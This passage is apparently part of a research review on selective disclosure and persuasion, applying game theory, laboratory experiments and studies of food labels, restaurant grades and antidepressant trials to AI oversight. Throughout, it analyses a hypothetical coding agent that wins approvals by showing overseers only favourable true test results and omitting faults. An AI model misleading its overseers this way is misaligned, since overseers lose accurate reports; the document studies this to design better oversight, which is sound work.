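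The main assumption is that some weighted average of the systems' payoffs is close to the user's payoff. If Uᵢ(a, y) is system i's payoff from action a in state y, and u(a, y) is the user's, there must be weights wᵢ that are at least 0 and add up to 1, and a constant c, such that

Σ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c is within ε of u(a, y)

for every action and every state. The set of all such weighted averages is called the *convex hull* of the systems' payoffs, so the user's payoff must be within ε of the convex hull, apart from the constant. For example, suppose several medical AI systems all want patients to recover, but each also favours the drugs of the company that sponsors it. If every drug company sponsors one, the biases can cancel out in the average, even though no single system is unbiased.

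For an example with migrations, suppose agents A and B each gain 1 when the overseer decides correctly. A also gains 2 from each approval, and B gains 2 from each refusal. The average of their payoffs is 1 for a correct decision plus a constant 1, so ε is 0. The table compares A's best test with full disclosure, per 100 migrations:

| | Overseer right | Approvals | A's payoff | B's payoff | Average payoff |
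|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's best test | 70 | 60 | 190 | 150 | 170 |
| Full disclosure | 100 | 30 | 160 | 240 | 200 |

A prefers its best test, but B would rather reveal everything, and the overseer will listen to B, so the first outcome is not an equilibrium.

Collina and colleagues' first theorem generalises this. If a perfectly aligned system could lead the user to her best action, then in every equilibrium her payoff is within 2ε of what that system would give her. To see why, suppose she would gain more than 2ε if one of the systems switched to the aligned system's policy. She would take the same action whichever system switched. Because the systems' average payoff follows hers to within ε, the average would rise and at least one system would gain by switching, so this could not be an equilibrium. With agents A and B, competition therefore closes the whole gap between the prior and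 full information, whereas A alone would close none of it.

The convex-hull condition is sufficient but not necessary. If one agent cares only about approvals and the other only about refusals, no weighted average of their payoffs depends on whether a migration is safe. The smallest possible ε is then 0.5, and the theorem guarantees nothing. Yet two such agents disclosed everything in the previous example. Collina and colleagues note that Ravindran and Cui's theorem for opposed senders can apply only when the receiver has a different best action in every state. That holds in the migration example but not in most real decisions.

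The second theorem assumes a user who doesn't act strategically. In every round she honestly reports how much she expects to gain from each action, and at the end she chooses with occasional mistakes, as in the Boltzmann model. An aligned system now needs only to teach her roughly what each action is worth. Collina and colleagues show that this is possible if her information and the systems' information are *substitutes*, meaning that having one makes the other less useful.

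The guaranteed payoff is the best possible payoff minus 2ε, minus allowances for her mistakes in choosing and for errors in her estimates. The allowance for estimation errors shrinks extremely slowly as the conversation gets longer. With two actions, payoffs between 0 and 1, and ε equal to 0, the formula guarantees a payoff within 0.5 of the best one only after more than 10¹⁹ rounds. Real conversations may do much better than this worst case, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

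In the third theorem, the user evaluates all the systems and then works only with the best one for her. Her payoff in every equilibrium is again within 2ε of what an aligned system would give her, this time without any assumption about who knows what. If she were getting less, any system could be chosen by adopting the aligned policy, and at least one would do better under the resulting decisions. This theorem looks the most practical of the three for an organisation choosing a supplier, but the organisation would have to measure how good its decisions are with each system, including its decisions to refuse.

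All three theorems require the systems to respond to each other. Collina and colleagues illustrate this with a prosecutor, a defence attorney and a judge, where the defendant is guilty with probability 2/3. The judge's payoff is the sum of the two lawyers' payoffs. If each lawyer ignores the other and acts as if they were the judge's only source of information, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge convicts by default. The defence attorney chooses an investigation that clears every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones. The judge is then right two thirds of the time, as often as if she had convicted everyone. An overseer who collects reports from two agents, each trained alone, could do equally badly.

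### Evidence for the convex-hull condition

Collina and colleagues test whether a weighted average of imperfect systems matches a person's preferences better than the best single system. They asked a language model to judge 1,000 ethical scenarios, then produced 100 variants by rewording the prompt. The target was the same model's answers to the original prompt. The best weighted average of the 100 variants had a mean squared error about 52 percent lower than the best single variant. When the target was people's average ratings of films, the reduction was about 71 percent. An unweighted average did worse than the best single variant on the films.

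They also compared nine language models with individual people's answers to opinion surveys, and weighted combinations of the models again matched the answers more closely than the best single model did. These results make the condition more plausible, but they measure average error, while the theorems require a close match for every action in every state. The tests also compare opinions and ratings, which may not show what a system would gain from a user's decision.

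A separate set of simulations tests the third theorem. Collina and colleagues wrote two tables of payoffs by hand and built a third from film ratings, with five or six systems in each. They computed the equilibria for different groups of these systems. The user's payoff never fell below the theoretical bound and was usually above it. Adding a second system to the first usually improved the payoff significantly. No language model took part in these games, so the simulations check the theory's predictions for players who behave as the theory assumes.

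### If all the systems share the same bias

Averaging cannot remove a bias that every agent shares. Suppose ten agents all have agent A's payoff, with 2 for each approval and 1 for each correct decision. Each gets 190 per 100 migrations from A's best test and 160 from full disclosure. If they all use A's best test, none gains by revealing more, and the overseer is right 70 times in 100, just as with one agent. Every weighted average of their payoffs still contains the full bonus for approval, so adding copies does not reduce ε.

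Collina and colleagues show that ε is likely to be small if there are enough systems and each one's payoff is drawn independently and equals the user's payoff on average. With two actions and two states, their formula requires 254 systems to make ε at most 0.1 with 95 percent probability. Both assumptions are doubtful for models that developers train on similar data with similar rewards. If all the models are rewarded for approval, their errors will be biased in the same direction.

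However, one system with the opposite bias can be enough. If nine agents have A's payoff and the tenth has B's, we can put half the weight on one A, half on B and none on the rest, and ε is again 0. The weights don't have to reflect how many systems of each kind there are, and nobody needs to know the weights. The biases don't have to be equally strong either. If B gained only 1 from each refusal, a weight of 1/3 on A and 2/3 on B would still cancel them.

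A developer could therefore try to train one system to gain from any refusal, justified or not, and give it the same database access as the others. The equilibrium argument also assumes that each system chooses its policy separately. If one company trained both systems to serve its own interest in approvals, the second would have no reason to expose the first.

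## Laboratory experiments with people

On average, people in laboratory experiments are between naive and sophisticated, in that they allow for what a sender may be hiding, but not enough. The subjects, usually students, play sender and receiver for money. The experimenters control the state, so they can work out what each receiver should have concluded.

### What people infer from silence

Jin and colleagues tested unravelling with 324 subjects, mostly undergraduates, in a laboratory at Harvard Business School. In each of 45 rounds, a computer paired the subjects at random and showed each sender a secret number from 1 to 5, all equally likely. The sender could report the number or stay silent, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number and earned more the closer the guess was, up to 110 points. The sender's payoff depended only on the guess, rising from −29 points for a guess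 of 1 to 110 for a guess of 5.

In theory, senders report every number above 1, and receivers assume the number is 1 when the sender reports nothing. In one version of the experiment, subjects kept the same role throughout. In the other two, they switched roles at random, and in one of those they also learned the secret number after every round.

| | No feedback, fixed roles | No feedback, changing roles | Feedback, changing roles |
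|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects | 114 | 120 | 90 |
| Senders reporting a 1 | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| Senders reporting a 2 | 42% | 43% | 50% |
| Senders reporting a 3 | 82% | 78% | 85% |
| Senders reporting a 4 | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Senders reporting a 5 | 97% | 93% | 95% |
| Average hidden number | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
| Average guess after silence | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |

A completely naive receiver would guess 3 after silence, the average of all five numbers. In the first version, receivers guessed 2.24 on average when the hidden numbers averaged 1.73, so they moved about 60 percent of the way from the naive guess to the correct one. Guessing too high cost them about a tenth of what they could have earned in those rounds.

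Senders understood how receivers reacted to silence. At the end, senders in the first version estimated that receivers had guessed 2.27 after silence, which was almost exactly right. That guess was high enough for senders to gain by hiding a 2. Receivers understood senders less well. They thought senders had reported only 27 percent of 2s, when the true figure was 42 percent, and they underestimated the figure for 3s too. They therefore believed that silent senders held middling numbers more often than they did. Participants switched roles, and the same people who were shrewd as senders were too trusting as receivers, so an overseer who is good at presenting their own work favourably may still misread an agent's silence.

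People varied widely around these averages. When Jin and colleagues estimated how naive each receiver was, most were close to either fully naive or not naive at all. An agent that stays silent about a problem might therefore do well with some overseers and badly with others.

Receivers do not seem to guess high out of kindness to the sender. In extra sessions at New York University, Jin and colleagues had 26 subjects guess once more with a computer in the sender's place, so a high guess no longer benefited anyone. Their guesses rose by 0.2 on average, which could easily be due to chance. The computer only replayed an earlier human decision, but the result gives no reason to think people are more suspicious of silence from a machine.

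### How receivers learned to distrust silence

Feedback after every round almost eliminated receivers' tendency to guess too high after silence. With feedback, their guesses were 0.30 too high in the first 15 rounds and 0.03 too high in the last 15. Without feedback, their guesses in the last 15 rounds were still 0.59 too high with fixed roles and 0.42 too high with changing roles.

Subjects in the feedback sessions didn't need many corrections. They were receivers about half the time, and each saw a sender stay silent only seven or eight times on average over the whole experiment. After each silence, they immediately learned exactly what the sender had hidden.

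Senders responded to the growing scepticism by disclosing more. In the last five of the 45 rounds with feedback, they reported 67 percent of 2s and every 3. Unravelling predicts a shift in this direction, although senders still hid a third of the 2s.

Two other remedies did not work. After round 45, Jin and colleagues showed the subjects who had switched roles how often senders in their session had reported and hidden each number, which was enough to calculate the average hidden number. But over the next five rounds, subjects who had received no earlier feedback guessed 2.17 after silence, compared with 2.13 just before. Larger rewards did not help much either. When 57 receivers made one more guess for ten times the usual payoff, they lost 9 percent of what they could have earned, compared with 10.5 percent before, a difference that was not statistically significant.

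An organisation that wants sceptical overseers would therefore probably gain little from giving them statistics on how often agents leave things out. It would do better to let them judge a report, then immediately show them what was missing.

### When the sender picks its best evidence

A receiver can see that a sender is silent, but an agent that fills its report with its best test results leaves no visible gap. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) compared hiding evidence with selecting which evidence to show, in an experiment with 414 students at Columbia University and New York University.

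The computer chose a red or a yellow urn with equal probability. Each urn held balls marked A, B, C or D. In the red urn, 45 percent of the balls were As and 10 percent were Ds, and in the yellow urn these shares were reversed. The sender saw the urn's colour and several balls drawn from it, but could show the receiver only some of the balls. The receiver then stated how likely the urn was to be red. More accurate answers gave the receiver a better chance of winning 100 points, while the sender earned one point for each percentage point in the receiver's answer.

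Receivers always knew how many balls the sender had drawn and how many the sender could show. Students kept the same role for 30 rounds and changed partners each round. After every round they saw the urn's colour and all the balls the sender had drawn. The table gives results for the last 15 rounds. Its measure of the information sent is the correlation between the urn's colour and the best guess a perfect reasoner could make from the sender's message, given how senders in that version behaved.

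| Balls drawn | Most the sender can show | Share of this limit used | Information sent | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 66% | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 1 | 100% | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| 50 | 1 | 100% | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 3 | 63% | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 3 | 95% | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 3 | 97% | 0.39 | 0.22 |

Senders left out about a third of their balls when they could show all of them. When they had 10 or 50 to choose from, they showed nearly as many as the limit allowed and mostly picked the best ones. Farina and colleagues point out that requiring senders to show the maximum number would change almost nothing in those cases, because hardly anyone showed fewer.

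The three-ball results also show that letting senders choose which balls to show can increase the information they convey. Senders conveyed more when they picked three balls from ten than when they had only three, as the theory predicted. When the receiver knows that the sender had ten balls, a poor selection is strong evidence of a yellow urn. With 50 balls, most of this advantage disappears because almost every sender can find three good ones.

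Receivers allowed for selection, but not enough. When the sender had drawn a single ball and showed an A, receivers put the probability of a red urn at 82 percent on average, which is about right. When the sender had 50 balls to choose from, their average estimate fell to 64 percent. If every sender showed their best ball, the right answer would be about 50 percent, since 50 draws from a yellow urn nearly always include an A. Some senders were more candid, so the best answer was a little higher, but receivers' estimates were still too high. Across messages of similar quality, receivers lowered their estimates roughly two thirds to four fifths as much as a perfect reasoner would have.

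Receivers made mistakes of similar size whether senders hid evidence or selected it. Selection distorted receivers' decisions more overall because senders used it much more often.

Feedback was less effective here than in the experiment by Jin and colleagues, even though receivers saw everything the sender had left out. One likely reason is that the feedback was harder to learn from. In the earlier experiment, a receiver who guessed 3 and learned that the hidden number was 1 knew how large the mistake was, whereas a receiver here who said 64 percent and then saw a yellow urn could not tell whether 64 percent was too high. These receivers also never played the sender's role, and real overseers would not either.

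Degan, Li and Xie (2019), in *Persuasion Bias in Science*, tested a similar problem in which a researcher wants an evaluator's approval. In the version that Cotton (2017) outlines in a discussion with the same title, the researcher sees one piece of evidence and either reports it or draws a second and reports that instead.

In theory, being able to draw a second time can hurt the researcher, just as the agent lost its approvals when it ran the test suite three times and the overseer was sophisticated.

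In Degan and colleagues' experiment, researchers behaved as the theory predicted, but evaluators departed from it significantly. Researchers always benefited from being able to manipulate the evidence, as we would expect if evaluators corrected too little for the second draw.

People may fail to correct for missing evidence because they never think of it. Enke's *What You See Is All There Is* (2020) found that many participants used only the information in front of them, and that many of these participants did not think of the unseen information at all. Telling an overseer how many tests an agent ran might therefore help, although the receivers in the urn experiment knew this number and still made mistakes.

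### Senders who held back from misleading

Some senders earned less because they were more honest. When senders could show three balls out of 50, Farina and colleagues found that 71 percent behaved roughly as the theory predicts. Another 17 percent, whom they call *deception averse*, showed their best balls when the urn was red but avoided doing so when it was yellow. These senders earned an average of 51 points per round, compared with 65 for the first group. When senders could show three balls out of ten, 9 percent were deception averse, and they fell further behind, earning 32 points per round compared with 60.

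These senders are the main reason messages were so much more informative than predicted when there were 50 balls. The experiment may therefore understate how harmful selective reporting by an AI agent would be. An agent trained only to win approval would have no reason to give up those points. Training might make an agent similarly reluctant to mislead, but an experiment with students cannot show whether it does.

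Deception-averse senders also make compulsory disclosure less useful. When senders could show every ball they had, some deception-averse senders left out good balls because the urn was yellow, so their omissions were informative. In simulations by Farina and colleagues, forcing all senders to show every ball had mixed effects because it removed this information along with the self-serving omissions.

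### When the sender announces its policy first

Fréchette and colleagues tested cheap talk, verifiable disclosure and Bayesian persuasion in one experiment. An urn holds two blue balls and one red ball, and the computer draws one. The receiver tries to guess its colour, and the sender earns money whenever the guess is red. The sender announces a policy for what to say about each colour, then sees the ball and can secretly revise the policy. The announced policy applies only with a known probability, as in the model of partial commitment described earlier. In some versions the sender may lie, and in others the sender can only state the true colour or say nothing.

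More commitment should increase the amount of information if lies are allowed and reduce it if they are forbidden. For example, 300 draws might include 100 red and 200 blue.

If lies are allowed, a sender who revises will always say "red". Suppose the announced policy is completely honest but applies only 20 percent of the time. The receiver hears "red" for all 100 red balls and 160 blue ones, so the message is right only 38 percent of the time and the receiver ignores it. If the policy applies 80 percent of the time, the receiver hears "red" for the 100 red balls but only 40 blue ones, so the message is right 71 percent of the time and worth believing.

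When lies are forbidden, the sender would like to stay silent about red balls so that receivers also guess red when it is silent about blue ones. This fails at 20 percent commitment because the announced policy can produce silence for only 20 red balls, while senders who can revise their messages stay silent about 160 blue ones. Receivers therefore treat silence as a sign of blue, senders have to reveal the red balls, and receivers learn every ball's color. At 80 percent commitment, silence covers 80 red balls and as few as 40 blue ones, so the sender can hide another 40 blue balls and receivers will still guess red. With full commitment, the predicted outcome is the same whether or not lies are allowed, and receivers guess red for half of the blue balls.

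The subjects' behaviour changed in the predicted directions. As commitment rose, senders conveyed more information when lies were allowed and less when they were forbidden. Receivers also responded more to the announced policy when it was more likely to apply.

With full commitment, senders conveyed more information when lies were forbidden, although the theory predicts no difference. Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of this gap to *commitment blindness*, meaning that some senders act as if their announcement did not bind them. When lies are allowed, these senders announce that they will always say "red", which tells the receiver nothing. When lies are forbidden, they reveal every red ball and stay silent about blue ones, which tells the receiver everything. In the versions with partial commitment, Fréchette and colleagues compared what the same person chose before and after seeing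 the ball, and found a group who behaved this way.

A ban on lying therefore helped receivers more than it should have in theory. But the extra benefit came from a mistake by senders, and an AI agent trained on many cases might not make the same mistake.

### How people respond to a persuasive message

Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022), in *Supplement to "Rules and Commitment in Communication"*, looked more closely at receivers in a simpler version of the experiment with 70 subjects, full commitment and only two messages. Receivers guessed red 57 percent of the time when the announced policy and the message made red at least as likely as blue, and 11 percent of the time when red was less likely. The message's wording also affected their guesses when it should not have. When the evidence favoured red, receivers guessed red 62 percent of the time if the message was "red" but only 38 percent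 if it was "blue".

Most receivers were still fairly consistent. For 89 percent of them, a personal threshold accounted for more than 80 percent of their guesses. About a quarter of receivers had thresholds within five percentage points of a perfect reasoner's, while others demanded too much evidence or too little.

This variation makes the theory's best policy less effective. In the migration example, the agent's best test produces 60 passes in 100, and each pass leaves the overseer's belief exactly at the threshold of 0.5. Fréchette and colleagues report that in experiments by Nguyen and by Au and Li, receivers whose belief was exactly 0.5 did what the sender wanted only about half the time. If overseers behaved like this, the agent would get about 30 approvals instead of 60.

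The agent would then do better with a more convincing test, though not necessarily a fully revealing one. Against the receivers in the experiment by Fréchette and colleagues, the sender's most profitable policy hid only slightly less information than the theoretical optimum. Unpredictable overseers can therefore lead an agent to reveal more, but they also make mistakes.

### Raising the threshold

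Fréchette and colleagues also tested whether a more demanding receiver gets better information. In another version with full commitment and 72 subjects, they paid receivers $2 for correctly guessing blue but only 67 cents for correctly guessing red, so a rational receiver would guess red only if it was at least 75 percent likely, instead of 50 percent.

To compare the two versions, the researchers calculated the correct posterior probability of red after each message. They then took its average when the ball was red and subtracted its average when the ball was blue. The difference is 0 if the messages reveal nothing about the ball's color and 1 if they always reveal it. In theory, the higher threshold should have raised the difference from 0.25 to 0.63. In the experiment, it rose from 0.30 to 0.42, about a third of the predicted increase.

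One reason is that a significant minority of senders chose policies that would have persuaded a receiver with a threshold of 50 percent but not one with a threshold of 75 percent. If an agent made the same mistake, an overseer with the higher threshold would refuse its requests, avoiding wrong approvals but also turning down good migrations.

### From students to overseers

Receivers trusted silence too much in more than one laboratory and with more than one set of numbers. Jin and colleagues found that receivers without feedback guessed 0.45 too high in sessions with 212 subjects at New York University, compared with 0.48 in the matching Harvard sessions. In a version with ten possible numbers and 84 subjects, the error was 0.80 on a scale about twice as long.

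However, all these subjects were in university laboratories, and the tasks had no real-world content. Experience could make overseers better than students at spotting omissions. A database engineer may notice that a report omits table locks, but students in an abstract task have no background knowledge to make a missing number stand out.

But the laboratory also makes the receiver's task easier in some ways. Receivers knew what the sender wanted, what it could say and, in the urn experiment, how much evidence it had. Farina and colleagues told receivers the number of balls so that mistaken beliefs about it could not explain the results. An overseer who doesn't know how many tests an agent ran could also misjudge that number.

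Overseers also rarely get such good feedback. Suppose an overseer approves 20 migrations whose reports don't mention locks, and 10 of them are unsafe. If people notice the damage from only one of those 10, the overseer sees one failure in 20 and may conclude that such reports are 95 percent reliable. The overseer would then learn to trust silence more.

An organisation could give overseers better feedback through practice cases, in which they read a report on a migration with a known outcome, make a decision, and then see the outcome and everything the agent left out. The experiment by Jin and colleagues suggests that fewer than ten cases each might be enough for overseers to learn to interpret simple silence. Learning to interpret selected evidence would probably take more, since receivers in the urn experiment were still too optimistic in rounds 16 to 30.

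The practice cases would also need to resemble the overseer's real work. Jin and colleagues cite an experiment by Li and Schipper in which subjects had trouble applying what they learned with one set of possible states to a different set. An overseer who has learned to ask about missing lock checks in database migrations might not think to ask what is missing from a security review.

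## Evidence from markets and published drug trials

Firms choose which true facts about their products to release. The unravelling argument predicts that all but the worst firms will disclose everything, but Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, review evidence from health care, education and finance and conclude that firms often don't. When a law makes disclosure compulsory, researchers can see what firms had been leaving out and whether customers had already guessed it.

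### Fat labels on salad dressing

Nutrition labels were voluntary on most US food products until the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990 required them. *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (Mathios, 2000) compared supermarket sales of salad dressing before and after the change.

Before the labelling law, every low-fat dressing had a label and most of the fattier ones did not. A dressing without a label was therefore probably a fattier one, as the theory predicts. But unravelling was incomplete, since the unlabelled dressings still varied widely in fat content. With full unravelling, the makers of medium-fat dressings would have added labels to distinguish them from the fattiest. They may have had no reason to do so if shoppers only wanted to know whether a dressing was low in fat, because a medium-fat dressing would then gain nothing from a label, as in the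 approve-or-refuse model.

Mathios found that the fattiest salad dressings lost a significant share of their sales once labels became compulsory. This does not prove that shoppers had been naive, because even sophisticated shoppers would have bought less of these dressings after seeing the labels. Suppose the unlabelled dressings ranged from 6 to 18 grams of fat per serving, with an average of 12. A sophisticated shopper would expect a dressing without a label to have 12 grams, and so would underestimate the fattiest one by 6 grams, while a naive shopper would underestimate it by more.

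A before-and-after comparison can also reflect other changes, such as a general move away from fatty food. Such a move seems less likely to explain a fall concentrated in the fattiest dressings, since shoppers could not easily identify those without labels. They may have had some idea, though, because a creamy dressing usually has more fat than a vinaigrette.

### Hygiene grades in restaurant windows

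Inspectors in Los Angeles County had scored restaurants for years, but restaurants did not have to show customers the results. In November 1997, a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens, and a month later the county voted to introduce grade cards. From 16 January 1998, every restaurant received a card at its next inspection, with an A for a score of at least 90 out of 100, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79. Some cities in the county required restaurants to display the card at once, but others took months to do so, and display was optional there until then.

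Cities adopted the rule at different times, and inspections came at random, so some restaurants had cards while others were still waiting for them. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie (2003) used these differences in timing to separate the effect of the cards from other changes. They also accounted for two changes in the scoring rules, one of which had raised scores by about 8 points before the cards existed.

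| Effect of grade cards | Display compulsory | Display voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection score | +4.4 points | +3.25 points |
| Revenue with an A | +5.7% | +3.3% |
| Revenue with a B | +0.7% | Not clearly different from an A |
| Revenue with a C | −1% | Not clearly different from an A |

Before restaurants displayed hygiene grade cards, their revenue did not respond to changes in their hygiene scores. When display was compulsory, an A increased revenue, but when it was voluntary, restaurants with a B or C did not do measurably worse than those with an A. Jin and Leslie suggest that customers assumed a restaurant without a card had not been inspected yet.

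In Dye's model, a sender with bad news passes for one with no news, just as a restaurant hiding a bad card can pass for one that has no card. In the first three months of 1998, it was reasonable to guess that a restaurant showing no card had none, because about 85 percent of restaurants had none on a typical day. By the last three months of the year, only 4 percent had none.

Restaurants' scores rose almost as much with voluntary display as with compulsory display. This could reflect unravelling, but Jin and Leslie warn that restaurants in the voluntary cities may have been preparing for a compulsory rule. In another voluntary grading scheme, *Incomplete Disclosure* found that the better A restaurants tended not to display their grades, while the weaker As and stronger Bs did. The study's explanation is that a restaurant can appear more confident by not advertising its grade. If so, the best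 senders may stay silent as well as the worst.

The cards also seem to have influenced the inspectors. After the cards were introduced, an unusual number of restaurants scored exactly 90, the minimum for an A. Jin and Leslie think it more likely that inspectors overlooked a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short than that restaurants stopped paying for improvements once they reached an A. According to the Transparency Policy Project, the share of restaurants with an A rose from 58 percent at the start to 83 percent by 2003. More lenient scoring may explain some of that rise.

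### Did the grades prevent food poisoning?

To find out whether kitchens had really become cleaner, Jin and Leslie compared hospital admissions for food-related illness in Los Angeles with those in the rest of California, and with admissions for other digestive disorders, which grade cards should not affect. They concluded that the cards had reduced food-related admissions by about 20 percent.

This became one of the best-known results in research on disclosure. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) identified debates about adopting restaurant grades and found that officials or commentators cited the result in 61 percent of them. Ho and colleagues then extended the hospital data from 5 years to 26, added reports of confirmed infections, and concluded that the result did not hold up.

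Southern California had suffered one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, apparently caused mainly by contamination at a single egg ranch. Infections peaked in 1994 and 1995, then fell across the region, and were still falling when Los Angeles introduced its grade cards. In 1998, the reported salmonella rate fell by 20 percent in Los Angeles and by 41 percent in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants. Ho and colleagues also ran the original model as if the rest of Southern California had introduced grade cards in 1998. They estimated about the same "effect" there as in Los Angeles, although none of those counties had changed its grading policy.

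Ho and colleagues also found that the model wrongly assumed the same trend for food-related and other digestive admissions in the comparison area, where food-related admissions were falling and the others were rising. When they allowed separate trends, the effect disappeared with the rest of Southern California as the comparison. With all of California as the comparison, the estimates shrank by more than a third. The estimates were no longer distinguishable from zero once the researchers also included campylobacter, a common cause of food poisoning that the original study had left out.

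In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their original conclusion about Los Angeles and the rest of the state. They reported that the fall was pronounced compared with central and northern California, but agreed that it was not significant compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles rule may also have improved hygiene in nearby counties. In the title of their response, Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) asked whether grading in Los Angeles could immediately have cut illness by 20 percent across all of Southern California. That seems unlikely, because San Diego is 120 miles away and infections were already falling before the cards existed.

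The hospital result is therefore weak evidence that the grades worked. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, but without the fall in illness as evidence, it is harder to tell whether scores rose because kitchens were cleaner or because inspectors were more lenient.

Evidence from other cities is mixed. Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) reports on a study in which researchers concluded that the city's grades reduced infections. But Ho (2012), in *Fudging the Nudge*, examined more than 700,000 inspections in ten places and concluded that New York's inspectors differed too much from one another for the grades to be reliable.

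Where and how a score appears also affects how customers respond. *Digitizing Disclosure* found that posting San Francisco's restaurant hygiene scores on the review website Yelp reduced customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12 percent, compared with higher-scoring ones. An alert shown only for restaurants with poor scores reduced them by a further 9 percent. An overseer might likewise miss a failed check in a full report but notice it in a warning at the top.

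### Films that critics did not see

Film studios usually show films to critics before release but sometimes withhold them. Withheld films tend to be below average, as Brown, Camerer and Lovallo note in a 2013 paper, so a sophisticated moviegoer would lower their expectations when a film opens without reviews.

Many moviegoers seem not to infer that a film is bad when its studio withholds it from critics before release. In *To Review or Not to Review?*, Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012) studied 1,303 widely released films and found that withheld films earned 10 to 30 percent more in US cinemas than otherwise expected, and that their audiences tended to be disappointed. Studios chose which films to withhold, so those films may have differed from the others in ways the statistical analysis didn't account for. For example, studios may withhold films with loyal fans who would have come whatever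 the critics wrote. Brown and colleagues accept that such selection may play a role.

An earlier draft of *To Review or Not to Review?*, based on 856 films, reports that films withheld from critics before release earned 15 percent more in US cinemas but had no such advantage abroad or in DVD sales. If the US advantage came from an appeal that the data did not capture, we would expect some of it to appear in those markets too. Reviews were usually available by the time films reached those markets, so withholding a film from critics could no longer help it.

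The draft also estimated that moviegoers think only one or two steps ahead about studios' choices, much as people do in laboratory experiments. Yet studios withheld only 7 percent of films, which suggests that they expected audiences to be more suspicious than audiences were. An AI agent would not need a correct theory of its overseers to take advantage of a similar lack of suspicion, because training for approval would reinforce whatever omissions won approval.

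### Antidepressant trials that never reached the journals

Drug companies have shown the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and doctors different selections of the same evidence. A company that wants the FDA to approve a drug must register its supporting trials with the agency and submit the results. Doctors mostly rely on medical journals, where companies don't have to publish their trials.

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the two records for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients in total.

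| FDA's judgement of the trial | Number of trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94 percent) appeared positive in the journals, while 51 percent of the trials in the FDA's records were positive. We can treat a positive article as a signal, like a pass on the coding agent's test. Such an article appeared for 97 percent of the positive trials and 31 percent of the others, so a reader who knew those rates would put the probability that the trial was really positive at 37/48, or 77 percent. But few readers could have known them, because journals don't show which trials went unpublished.

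The selection made the drugs look better than they were. Their average benefit over placebo, in standard deviations, was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data. Every drug still beat placebo when Turner and colleagues combined all its trials, so the selection had not made useless drugs look effective. Because they compared two accounts of the same trials, no outside event such as a salmonella outbreak could explain the difference between the journals and the FDA's data. They could not tell how much of the selection came from companies withholding trials and how much from journals rejecting them.

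### What changed after trial registration

Researchers who register a trial must state publicly, before the results are known, that the trial exists and which outcome will count as its main result. The US register, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs or supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later.

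Kaplan and Irvin checked whether changes in industry funding or placebo use could explain the drop, and found that neither did. But registration began for all the trials at about the same time, so Kaplan and Irvin had no unregistered trials from the later period for comparison. Ordinary care for heart patients had also improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit.

The same study also found that 12 of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome, which makes registration a more convincing explanation. If the researchers had been free to choose the main outcome after seeing the data, about half of the later trials could have appeared successful, close to the 57 percent before 2000.

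Registering an outcome does not ensure that the published article reports it. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against their registered or published plans. On average, the articles correctly reported 76 percent of the planned main outcomes and added about five outcomes per trial without saying they were new. The team wrote to the journals about the 58 trials with discrepancies, and the journals published only 23 letters. The plans made these changes possible to detect, but the journals had not caught them before publication and often did not correct them afterwards.

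Reporting has nevertheless improved. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the antidepressant comparison for four newer drugs. Of 15 trials that the FDA did not consider positive, 7 were published as not positive, compared with 3 of 36 in the earlier study. Journals overstated the average benefit by 0.05, down from 0.10. Trial registration may explain part of the improvement, but journal policies and the law on reporting results also changed over those years.

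### From companies to coding agents

Of these cases, the antidepressant trials most resemble a coding agent's request. The sender has many true results, and a reader who sees only the published ones cannot tell how many are missing. The FDA got a fuller record than doctors did because it could refuse approval without one. An overseer has the same power if it is willing to refuse and can check that the record is complete.

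Checking reports should be easier for software than for medicine, because the system that runs an agent's tests can log each one automatically, whereas a trial register depends on researchers to fill it in. But the log would miss a fault that the agent noticed only while reading the code. Somebody also has to compare the agent's report with the log, and medical journals often failed to make the equivalent check against the register.

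Consumers resemble overseers less closely, because a shopper can choose among dozens of dressings and loses little by picking the wrong one, while an overseer usually has one request to judge and may be risking a database. The market studies also measure sales and revenue rather than how often buyers made the right choice. A shopper who knows exactly how much fat is in a dressing may still prefer it. The migration example does have a right answer, so an organisation could measure how a reporting rule affects its overseers' mistakes.

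Public reporting can also change the work itself. In a 2003 study cited by Ho and colleagues, Dranove, Kessler and others concluded that report cards on heart surgery did more harm than good because they affected which patients hospitals selected. An agent judged on the share of its migrations that pass could likewise avoid the difficult ones while still submitting only true and complete reports.

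## Tests on language models

The coding agent in our examples wins extra approvals by choosing which true facts its overseer sees. A real language model might be able to do this when told to persuade, and it might also do it without being asked. Most experiments so far test whether models can do it when told to, and several also let the model lie.

### Persuading another model

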